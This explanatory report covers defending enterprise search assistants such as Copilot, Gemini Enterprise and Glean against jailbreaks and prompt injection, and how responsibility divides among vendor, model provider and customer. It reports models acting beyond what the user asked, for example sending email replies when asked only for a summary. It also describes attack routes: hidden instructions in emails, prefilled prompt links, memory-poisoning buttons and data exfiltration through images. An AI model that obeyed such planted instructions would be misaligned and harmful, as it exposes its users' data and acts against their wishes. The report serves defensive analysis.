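# Vendor responsibilities for defending enterprise search and assistant platforms against jailbreaks and prompt injection

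## How a company's AI assistant works and how attackers reach it

An enterprise assistant answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files, chats and business records. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini Enterprise and Glean. Each combines a search engine with a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The search engine finds documents relevant to the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

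A company's AI assistant involves three parties. The platform vendor sells the assistant and runs the software between the model and the data. The model provider, which may be the same firm, trains the model. The customer buys the assistant and owns the data it searches. Attackers can reach the assistant through that data, because outsiders write much of what arrives in a company's mailboxes and shared folders, and a language model may carry out commands it finds there.

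The example company from here on is an invented wholesaler with 5,000 staff. Its assistant connects to the mail system, the shared files and the customer records. Anyone can find the email address of one of the company's account managers, so an outsider with no company account or password can email her.

### One question, step by step

To ask the assistant what delivery dates the company promised a certain customer, the account manager first signs in. Her company decides what proof of identity to require, and the vendor's software or a separate identity service enforces it. According to Microsoft's architecture guide, Copilot follows whatever multifactor and device rules a company already has. Once she has signed in, the assistant uses her permissions, so it can open what she can open.

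When an employee types a question, the vendor's software turns it into a search. Beforehand, connectors, the software links to the mail system, the file store and the customer database, have brought in documents. The vendor's software has cut these into short passages and stored a numerical summary of each one's meaning. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage ingestion and indexing. The software then picks out and ranks the passages closest to the question. The customer chooses which connectors to switch on and who may open which file. The vendor runs the search and drops whatever the employee may not open, a step called permission trimming. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, accounts, the public web and anything the employee attaches among Copilot's sources.

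Next, the vendor's software combines its standing instructions, the account manager's question and the passages that the search returned into one long text, which it gives to the model. If the outsider has sent an email that mentions delivery dates, that email may now be a few lines below her question.

The model then generates a reply. Depending on the product, the vendor may host the model itself or call it on the model provider's servers. According to *How M365 Copilot Works in 7 Layers*, an unofficial explainer from A Guide to Cloud, Copilot's OpenAI models run on Microsoft's own Azure service, and no customer data goes to OpenAI.

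The model can reply with an answer or with a request to run another search, draft a message or update a record. The model only writes the request, and the vendor's code carries it out. Microsoft describes a round of this kind in Copilot, which runs further searches and safety and compliance checks after the model replies, and generates commands for the app. Finally, the vendor's app displays the result, including any links and images, for the account manager to read.

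The vendor's code handles nearly everything between sign-in and display. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) raises the privacy concern that in cloud systems like this one, the service provider may see the questions and the retrieved passages. That access is an advantage for defence, because the vendor is best placed to know both where a passage came from and what the assistant is about to do with it.

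Attackers can target several of these steps. They can plant content before the software indexes it, distort the search, place instructions in passages that the model will read, or question the assistant until it reveals protected material. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin with planted content. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers propose defences at that point. At the example company, the outsider can plant content by sending one email.

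### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to break its own rules, for example by writing something its provider trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. It is direct if the attacker types it as the prompt, and indirect if the attacker hides it in content the assistant reads.

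| | Who attacks | Who suffers | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The model provider and the vendor, and anyone the forbidden output hurts | Output that the model's rules forbid |
| Direct injection | Normally the user | Whoever built or runs the application | Behaviour the application's builder ruled out, such as revealing its configuration |
| Indirect injection | An outsider who need never touch the assistant | The user and the user's employer | Company data, an action in the user's name, or a slanted answer |

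These terms are used less consistently in the field than in the table. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* (Microsoft, December 2024) treats "direct prompt attack" and "jailbreak" as the same thing. OWASP, the nonprofit behind a widely used list of AI security risks, also groups the two, according to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objects to merging them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns that developers who think injection means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing will conclude that it is the model provider's problem and leave their own applications open to attack. That would be a bad mistake in enterprise search. Ho also ranks indirect attacks as the greater risk, because they can let someone outside the company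 reach privileged information.

Some cases do not fit the table neatly. Suppose a supplier sends the account manager a contract containing hidden instructions, and she pastes the text into the assistant to get a summary. This is indirect injection even though the instructions arrive in the prompt box under her name, because the supplier wrote them, she does not know they are there, and her employer stands to lose. It is difficult for the vendor to handle because the software cannot easily tell where her words stop and the supplier's begin. If she had attached the file instead, the software could at least have labelled it.

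A link that fills in the prompt is harder to classify as direct or indirect injection. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes web buttons and emailed links that open the reader's assistant with a prompt already entered and run it on the click. The model receives the text as the user's own prompt, although an outsider wrote all of it. Under Willison's (2024) test, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires joining trusted and untrusted text. These links meet that requirement because the vendor's instructions and the outsider's prompt end up in one input. The injection is direct, but the attacker is an outsider and the user is the victim, as in an indirect injection. Vendors therefore can't assume that a prompt is trustworthy because it comes from a signed-in employee, and the assistant should not run prefilled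 text until the employee has read it and pressed send.

The last case involves no outsider. A curious employee keeps rephrasing her request until the assistant returns a spreadsheet of salaries. If human resources had left the file open to all staff, the problem is oversharing, and the fix is to change the file's permissions. If she didn't have access to the file and the assistant retrieved it anyway, the vendor's access control failed, because it should have blocked the file however she worded the request. She attacked the prompt only if her wording overcame a refusal to discuss pay. That would be direct injection if the refusal came from the assistant's instructions, or a jailbreak if it came from the model's own training. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in March 2026, defines prompt injection partly as an attempt to get information to which the user is not entitled.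 Under that definition, a permissions bug can be mistaken for prompt injection, and the vendor may fix the wrong thing.

### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

Vendors and providers tag each part of the input to show whether it comes from the vendor, the user or a search result. Providers also train their models to give each part its proper weight, but the tags work less reliably than one would hope.

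Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of the tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the words never changed, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when tags marked the whole conversation as user text, so the results followed the style of the text rather than its tags. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion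 was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Training has made models more resistant to familiar attacks. In one of the same team's tests, standard injections succeeded against most models in no more than 2% of attempts, but against one small model in 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models have mostly memorised what known attacks look like, which would leave them vulnerable to new ones. Results from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on office tasks, are consistent with that suspicion. Attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's recent Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in the result.

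Even a model that kept instructions and data perfectly apart would not be entirely safe, because legitimate business content is full of instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. A useful assistant should act on the email if the approval is real, but the same words are an attack if the approval is invented. The paper argues informally, without a proof, that any fixed rule must either let some false claims through or block some true ones.

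They also tested how well models keep to the user's request. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails, identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant had already been authorized to act. The user had asked only for a summary, but Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent a reply for 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so most of these failures did not depend on the false claim. In a separate test, fixed attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that kept adjusting the context succeeded in 96.7% of attempts.

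The impossibility argument is strongest when an assistant has only the email to judge from. A vendor can weaken it by having the software look up the approval in the expense system, which the outsider cannot write to. But the vendor has to build such a check for each kind of claim, and many claims in ordinary email have no matching record.

### The SQL comparison and the confused deputy

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack security teams already knew, because both mix trusted and untrusted text. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command.

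The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison leads experienced people to expect an equivalent fix. Engineers can enforce a separation between commands and data in a database, but a language model processes both as text and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Filters, special training and markers around the data all try to impose that separation on a technology that lacks it. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

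A year earlier, Ho had reported a more optimistic expectation at Microsoft that newer models would get better at telling user instructions from retrieved data. The low success rates of standard attacks suggest that they have, but they still don't guarantee that separation as a parameterised query does. By April 2026, Google's security team was describing the problem in similar terms to the NCSC. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

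David C replaces the SQL comparison with an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. At the example company, the outsider cannot open customer records, but the assistant can because it works with the account manager's permissions. The assistant also reads the outsider's email, so if instructions in that email manipulate it, the outsider has in effect borrowed the account manager's access. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the vendor should assume that such attacks will sometimes succeed and use ordinary code to limit their effects. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

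He passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When the model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. At the example company, the assistant would lose access to the customer records as soon as the outsider's email entered its input. The rule is sound, but it makes the assistant less useful. The account manager's question about delivery dates may need both the customer's emails and the customer's record, and her employer bought the assistant to answer questions like that.

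### What a leak needs

Willison names three conditions that together are enough for an attacker to steal data. The assistant has access to private data. It takes in untrusted content, meaning any text that an outsider could have written or changed. And it has some route by which data can leave, such as an image that the app loads from an outside server, a link for the user to click, or a call to another service.

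An enterprise assistant has access to private data by design, and it is exposed to untrusted content as soon as somebody connects the mailbox. The vendor can remove only the third condition, the ability to send data out, without making the product far less useful. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including Slack, Google's NotebookLM and Microsoft 365 Copilot (the flaw known as EchoLeak). He observes that vendors usually responded by blocking the ways data could be sent out.

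The three conditions cover only leaks. An outsider who wants the assistant to call a fraudulent invoice urgent needs only a place in the input and an employee who believes the summary, with no private data or exit required. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) demonstrated a similar attack on a Dutch bank's assistant in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. They sent a transfer of two euro cents with instructions in its description field. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The instructions arrived in a database record, which few people would think of as a document from a stranger. The example company's customer records can carry an attacker's instructions in the same way if a public contact form fills any of their fields.

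### What attackers have done so far

All of those were researchers' demonstrations, which show what a skilled attacker could have done to a given product at a given time. The attacks recorded in real use are cruder, and a fair share of them come from marketing departments.

Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields from health and finance to recipes. Each company had placed a prompt behind a button offering an AI summary, and the prompt also tried to store a lasting preference for that company in the memory of the reader's assistant. All were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools had made the technique about as easy as installing a plugin. Microsoft's count covers all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases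 Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

Hidden instructions for machines are rare on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, roughly one host in 87,000. Site operators had added about 81% of them, many to protect content or to catch automated visitors. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance with the injected instructions was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. But a phrase search finds only injections that use the stock phrases, and the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote contain none of them.

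Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to get better placement in AI answers, and a few unsophisticated injections aimed at stealing data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no starting figure, so the absolute increase could be small.

Attackers' interest appears to be growing more serious. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of a web page built to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools for indirect injection.

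Email is the most worrying channel for the example company, and evidence about it is only starting to appear. In October 2026 the security firm Barracuda described a phishing campaign in which each message carried a password-protected attachment for the employee and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The instructions told the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent, in case the employee had overlooked it. The sample looked like internal mail and carried a trusted spam score. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case of an assistant obeying the hidden instructions.

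## Dividing responsibility between vendor, model provider and customer

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email made the example company's assistant leak a customer's records. The company could complain that it had bought a finished product. The vendor could answer that the company had connected the mailbox, or that the model should have ignored the instruction, and the model provider could reply that the vendor had put a stranger's words into the prompt. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that writes security guidance, considers such disputes typical when nobody has settled responsibilities beforehand. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is one of several attempts to assign those responsibilities.

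### The case for vendor responsibility

The argument for putting most of the duty on the vendor rests on the principle that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should be responsible for preventing it. Only the vendor controls how the software assembles the model's input, what the app displays and which routes data can take out of the assistant. The customer can neither see nor repair these parts of the product, so the vendor owes it to the customer to defend them.

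Cost is a reasonable place to start because it differs so much between the parties. If attackers can carry data out through images that the app loads from outside servers, the vendor can change the display code once and protect every customer. The example company would have to train 5,000 people to notice a leak that happens before they finish reading the answer. The company also bears the loss, so the vendor has less reason to spend money on prevention unless it has a duty to.

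ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, assigns more responsibility to the user. It compares someone using an AI product to a driver, who is responsible for speeding or causing an accident. The comparison suits a jailbreak, where the user decides to misuse the product, but it fits indirect injection poorly, because the account manager only asked about delivery dates and a stranger supplied the instructions.

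A more serious difficulty is that one leak may have several cheap preventions. The vendor could have blocked the route the data took out, the customer could have corrected the permissions on an overshared folder, and the model provider could have trained a more resistant model. Identifying the cheapest option after an incident means comparing the costs of measures nobody took. It is easier to assign each control in advance. CoSAI does this by requiring exactly one accountable party per component, so that after an attack the parties ask which controls failed and who must repair each one.

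Under Microsoft's simpler rule, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. This usually gives the same result as the cost rule, since the firm that runs a piece of software can normally change it at the lowest cost. The results can differ for settings. Microsoft notes that a provider may offer a security control as an option for the customer to configure. The customer is then responsible for configuring it, even if the vendor could have set a safe default for everyone at almost no cost. The cost rule is better on this point because it would make the vendor responsible for the default.

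The second step of the argument, about control, is mostly right for ready-made products. For these products, which include Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, CoSAI makes the application's developer responsible for the standing instructions, the retrieved documents and the prompts that plan steps or call tools. The customer is responsible for what its users type, and the model provider for the model's built-in safety instructions. A company that built its own assistant on rented servers would be responsible for all of these except the built-in safety instructions. The customer stores the retrieved documents, and an outsider may have written them, but the vendor's software determines whether an outsider's email appears next to confidential records in the model's input.

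The customer also has some control. It manages connectors and file permissions, and it sometimes has a say in what the model reads. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a new data loss prevention (DLP) rule that lets administrators stop Copilot from drawing on email from outside domains. The rule would keep an outsider's malicious email out of Copilot's answers, but it would also exclude emails from an account manager's clients, even when the manager's question depends on them.

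Customers have real controls, including this switch, but the vendor decides which ones to build. Microsoft (2026) scheduled a preview of the switch for June 2026 and general release for late July, then postponed the general release to late January 2027. A company that wants the finished version has to wait until then.

The model provider also bears some responsibility. CoSAI holds it accountable for the base model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. However, the vendor usually picks the model. One small model in the tests by Ye and colleagues was far easier to attack than most, so a vendor that chose it to save money would weaken its own product. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires firms to re-run evaluations on any released model they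 intend to use and to assess the security risks of outside components.

EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw from Willison's list, supports the third step. Microsoft says a crafted email could make Copilot leak limited internal data without the victim's knowledge, and that it fixed the flaw with its own updates. Customers did not have to write or install a patch. CoSAI says the risks of buying a ready-made product include limited visibility into the model's behaviour and dependence on the provider's safety systems.

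A customer that cannot repair the product can still limit the damage from an attack. Microsoft points out that an attacker who hijacks Copilot reaches only data the user has permission to open. If an account manager can open every customer record, a successful injection puts all of them at risk. If she can open only her own accounts' records, the loss is much smaller. Only her employer can restrict her access, so the customer remains responsible for fixing its permissions even when the vendor is responsible for the injection.

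No vendor can promise to stop every attack, and ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A vendor therefore cannot have a duty to guarantee the result, but it can still have a duty to build the defences. How strict that duty should be depends on the kind of defence. Permission trimming and blocking the routes by which data could leave are done in ordinary code, so the vendor can reasonably promise that no wording in an email will get past them. An injection filter is a classifier that tries to spot attacks, and it will miss some, so the vendor can promise only to run it, test it and keep it current.

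### How published frameworks divide the work

Microsoft's shared responsibility model has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that employees use, and usage, which includes accounts, devices, policies and training. The application layer needs a safety system that inspects content sent to the model and traffic to and from plugins and connectors. Microsoft advises companies to start with ready-made products like Copilot, to minimise the expertise they need and the responsibility they take on. A customer that follows this advice can fairly expect Microsoft to run the application's safety system.

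Microsoft applies the shared responsibility model to Copilot in a planning guide based on Australian government security guidance. The customer alone handles staff training, usage policy and admin controls. Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for identity and access, data governance, plugins and data connections, and agents. In these areas, the customer chooses the settings, and Microsoft enforces them and keeps the platform sound. The customer is also responsible for any connector Microsoft did not develop.

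That last rule should make the example company answer only for defects in a connector it commissioned. Microsoft should answer for how Copilot treats the text that arrives through it. Suppose the company commissions a connector to its customer database, and an outsider uses the public contact form to plant instructions in a record. If the connector delivers the record correctly and Copilot then follows the instructions, the connector has no flaw for the company to fix.

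The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that publishes security standards, divides the work in more detail. Its AI Controls Matrix has 247 controls, with guidance for five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, cloud service provider and AI customer (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). In CSA materials, an orchestrated service provider runs a platform that integrates and governs models. An enterprise search vendor would normally be an application provider, and might also be an orchestrated service provider.

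Four of these controls directly address injection: checking what enters the model, checking what comes out, isolating tools and plugins, and helping the model tell instructions from data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) assigns all four to the providers and makes the customer responsible for evaluating what the providers have built. It assigns a fifth control, setting security boundaries for agents, to every party, including the customer. Of the published divisions, this one is closest to the argument for vendor responsibility. Unlike CoSAI's, it assigns the same control to several kinds of provider, so the vendor and the model provider may both be responsible for a missed injection.

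The control on telling instructions from data is also hard to meet in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that the vendor's server assembles the complete prompt, that markers separate the user's text from the system's instructions, and that the separation survives attempts to break it. The markers are easy to inspect, but the control requires a model that can "clearly distinguish" the two, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that markers do not achieve this. A vendor could have every marker in place and still sell a product that follows hidden instructions, so the attempts to break the separation are the most informative part of the audit.

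ETSI's standard is based on the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security, and Wired-Gov reports that the government will update the code to match the standard. The standard keeps the code's main roles. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. End-users are the employees and consumers who use it.

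The vendor is clearly a developer and the customer a data custodian, but either could be the system operator. ETSI's definition covers both a company that deploys an AI system within its own infrastructure and a business that deploys one for others under contract. ETSI gives operators some important jobs, such as logging what the system does. With a ready-made assistant, the example company cannot log events inside the vendor's servers, so the vendor has to do at least that part of the operator's work.

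ETSI requires both developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Developers must also supply security patches where possible. ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. However, the examples in the threat modelling provision are data poisoning and two privacy attacks, so a vendor could work through them all without considering injection.

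CoSAI's framework has a weakness in how it ties accountability to autonomy. It grades agents from level 0, which only provides information, to level 5, which makes decisions across domains without approval. At the two lowest levels, the user or the user's organisation keeps primary accountability for the agent's actions, on the grounds that a person starts or approves every operation. CoSAI gives search and question answering as examples of level 0. But a person who types a question has not approved the instructions in a stranger's email, and EchoLeak did not need an autonomous agent making decisions across systems. CoSAI's table of who answers for each part of the prompt is a better guide to responsibility for injection than its levels of autonomy.

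### Who holds each control

The table below assigns responsibility for each control in a ready-made assistant to the party that can change it. It follows the published frameworks where they agree.

| Control | Party that holds it | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions and sensitivity labels | Customer | The vendor's software obeys them |
| Permission trimming | Vendor | The customer keeps permissions accurate |
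| Choice of connectors | Customer | The vendor provides the switches |
| Connector software | Whoever developed it | The vendor answers for how the assistant treats the text it delivers |
| Assembly and labelling of the model's input | Vendor | The model provider supplies the tags |
| The model's own resistance to attack | Model provider | The vendor chooses and tests the model |
| Injection filter inside the assistant | Vendor | The customer may have to buy it separately |
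| Injection filter on incoming email | Email security supplier | The customer buys licences and reviews quarantined mail |
| Links, images and other exits | Vendor | The customer sets any options the vendor offers |
| Approval before the assistant sends or changes anything | Vendor | The customer sets the policy, and employees read before approving |
| Patches to the assistant | Vendor | The model provider corrects faults in the model |
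| Activity logs | Vendor | The customer reviews them |
| Staff training and usage policy | Customer | The vendor supplies guidance |

Seven of the thirteen responsibilities belong to the vendor alone. If the vendor also trains the model, as Google does for Gemini Enterprise, it is responsible for the model's resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection too. If another company provides the model, the customer may have no contract with that company, so the customer needs the vendor to be accountable for the choice of model.

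CoSAI assigns responsibility for content filtering inconsistently. Its general table makes the model provider accountable for filtering and the customer responsible for carrying it out, but its table for ready-made products gives the work to the product's provider. The second arrangement is more realistic for an assistant like Copilot because the filter has to run inside the vendor's software.

### Protection sold separately

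Making the vendor responsible for a control doesn't settle whether the vendor may charge extra for it. Glean sells two tiers of security. Protect comes with every deployment and includes permission enforcement, an isolated cloud environment, encryption, audit logs and rules about which content to index. Protection against prompt injection and jailbreaks requires Protect+, a separately licensed add-on. Protect+ also adds a beta feature that checks an agent's actions before they run, continuous scanning for sensitive content, and integrations with security companies such as Palo Alto Networks.

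Microsoft also charges extra, but for screening email. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a new feature of its email security product, Defender for Office 365, detects messages containing injections and quarantines the high-confidence ones before an assistant can process them. It is on by default, but only for customers with Defender's Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5, one of Microsoft's more expensive subscriptions. Microsoft (2026) later postponed general availability from early September to early October 2026.

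Vendors have a fair case for selling such defences separately. Customers' risks differ, and a company that connects its assistant only to an internal handbook needs a filter less than one that connects every mailbox. Filters cost money to run and to update as attacks change, and they sometimes block legitimate messages, so not every customer will want one. Because the Defender feature removes the message before delivery, it can also protect a company whose mailboxes feed another vendor's assistant instead of Copilot, which makes it a natural part of an email product.

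One argument for including injection defenses in the base product is that the vendor created the risk by designing and selling a product that reads strangers' text with an employee's permissions. The base product's access controls do little against the resulting attack, because the hijacked assistant requests only files that the employee may open. Customers also can't easily add their own defenses inside the vendor's software. At Glean, even the integrations with outside security firms belong to the paid tier. When defenses are priced separately, customers must decide whether to buy them, and those who know least about injection are the most likely to decline.

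Licensing can also leave gaps. A company that counted licences by counting staff would overlook shared mailboxes, such as a sales address that several employees read. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that strangers regularly email these mailboxes and that Copilot can use them on behalf of anyone with access. The article recommends a Plan 2 licence for every shared mailbox that receives outside email, and offers a script that finds them by searching 90 days of message records.

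The two vendors' cases are less alike than they first appear. Microsoft lists several injection defences within Copilot: classifiers that look for injected instructions, a requirement that users start or approve actions such as sending an email, and the removal of unnecessary routes for data to leave. The Defender feature adds an earlier layer, and charging for it is defensible because customers without it still have the other defences. Customers without Plan 2 can also use the DLP rule, which, as Office 365 for IT Pros notes, covers email that has already arrived.

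Glean's position is harder to justify. In its own comparison, the base tier has no injection protection beyond limits on what the user and the agent may access, although the underlying model will have whatever resistance its provider trained into it. Glean is sold for searching mail and shared files, so it should include a basic injection defence for that use. Advanced reports and custom policies could reasonably cost more.

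Free protection against data leaking through links and outside images matters more than a free filter, because filters miss some attacks. A vendor that gave every customer this protection and charged for the filter would protect its poorer customers better than one that did the opposite. Glean's comparison has no row for how the assistant handles links and outside images, so a buyer considering the base tier should ask about that before asking the price of the filter.

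### Legal duties and contract terms

Published frameworks assign duties but set no penalties. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and each organisation's own policies. EN 304 223 is an official European standard, which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt, but a vendor has to follow it only if a law or a contract requires it.

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm's obligations depend on its role and the system's level of risk. According to ETSI, a developer in its own scheme can be a "provider" under the Act when it places a system on the market or puts it into service, and a system operator can be a "deployer". The vendor of a ready-made assistant would therefore usually be the provider, and the example company the deployer. But ETSI adds that an operator can become a provider by changing the system, so a company that plans to modify its assistant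 heavily should first find out whether it would take on the provider's obligations.

Compliance with the Act would not show that a vendor has built the defences in the table. Bregkou compared the 247 controls in the CSA's matrix with the Act and found that it fully covers 50, partially covers 112 and does not cover 85. She attributes the gaps to the Act's focus on matters such as transparency, risk assessment and human oversight rather than infrastructure security. The figures describe the whole matrix, including controls for data centres and business continuity, so they do not measure how well the Act covers injection. The CSA also has an interest in showing that companies need its matrix in addition to the law.

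Data protection law divides the parties differently again. ETSI notes that an organisation may be a controller, a joint controller or a processor of personal data, depending on its role in creating and setting up the system. Broadly, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. For the same assistant, a vendor can therefore be a developer under the standard, a provider under the AI Act and a processor under data protection law. If the contract calls the vendor only "the supplier", the parties can dispute which duties the vendor accepted.

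People outside the contract will often seek compensation from the customer first. CoSAI cites a ruling that held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger an answer that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The airline had to pay $812.02. That case didn't involve an injection, but the example company could face a similar claim if its assistant leaked a customer's records. It would then need its contract with the vendor to recover any of the cost.

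Microsoft's public commitments for Copilot give customers more financial protection against copyright claims than against prompt injection. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers sued for copyright infringement over protected content that Copilot generated, and to cover an adverse judgment. On the same page, Microsoft describes technical defences against injection and promises to handle prompts, retrieved data and responses under its contractual data terms. The page contains no comparable offer to pay for losses from an attack. One plausible reason is that those losses depend heavily on the customer's permissions, which Microsoft does not set.

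That reason is a better argument for limiting the vendor's liability than for excluding it. CoSAI advises companies to agree on consequences and remedies in their contracts with each supplier, and ETSI recommends that contracts also set out what help the vendor will give during and after an incident. The example company could ask its vendor to accept liability when ordinary code fails, for instance if the assistant returns a file that the employee isn't allowed to open or sends data out by a route that the vendor said it had closed. For the injection filter, which will inevitably miss some attacks, the company could settle for a promise to keep it running and up to date. In return, the company would accept liability for the part of any loss caused by its own overshared files.

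## Filtering what enters the model

An input filter is software that inspects or changes text before it reaches the language model. It runs outside the model, so a vendor can update it at any time. A model's own resistance to attack comes from its training, which only the model provider can improve. The two are easy to confuse in test results. If a vendor quotes its model provider's score, that score measures the model's resistance and doesn't show whether the vendor filters input.

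Several defences could act in turn on the outsider's email to the account manager. The mail system might quarantine it, the search step might leave it out, or a classifier might flag the passage. The vendor might also mark the text as untrusted before the model reads it. If all of these fail, the company depends on the model's training.

### Classifiers

Most injection filters are classifiers, small models trained on labelled examples to tell attacks from ordinary text. The vendor's software cuts the text into pieces, and the classifier gives each piece a score between 0 and 1. If a score passes the threshold the vendor has set, the software drops the text, blocks the request or alerts someone. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate text.

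Microsoft's classifier, Prompt Shields, checks users' prompts for direct attacks and documents for indirect ones, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. Microsoft trained it on known attack techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. Other developers can use it, but it only flags text, so their applications need their own rules for handling what it flags.

Checking documents is harder than checking prompts, because business email is full of instructions to people, and most classifiers are given the passage without the employee's question. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a small model that was given both. The model caught 99.4% of attacks and flagged 2.6% of harmless items, while Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, given only the passage, flagged 69% of the harmless items. But Rai generated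 the training and test data in the same way, and did not test attackers who adapt.

A vendor can also use a full language model to judge whether a passage is meant to redirect the assistant. This model handles context better than a small classifier but costs more to run. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that it can also follow instructions, which gives attackers another target.

Other detectors monitor the internals of the assistant's model while it processes the text, but a vendor that rents its model usually lacks access to them. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five such methods and separated the injections that worked from those that the model ignored. They measured how often a detector scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. On one model, a detector called PIShield scored 90% for injections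 that failed but only 64% for those that succeeded. Another, Attention Tracker, scored 69% for failed injections and 95% for successful ones. A high overall catch rate can therefore come mostly from attacks that would have done no harm.

### Screening email and search results

The vendor or the email supplier also has to decide where to put the filter. The Defender feature described earlier checks each message once, before delivery, which protects every later question. But because the check runs before the employee asks anything, it can't compare the message with her request. It also misses text that arrives by another route, such as a public contact form that writes to the customer database.

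Screening search results happens later, when the question is known. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, describe a system that checks the 100 highest-ranked documents for each question. It gives each one a risk score:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here r is the document's relevance to the question, a measures signs of search manipulation (such as repeated keywords or copied text), and i measures how much the wording resembles instructions. The products ar and ir let a and i count differently in highly relevant documents. The system learns the weights b and β from examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The system skips documents that score above about 0.974 and passes along the first ten that remain, in their original order. The researchers chose that threshold to catch as many malicious pages as possible while removing no more than 0.5%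 of clean documents from a calibration set.

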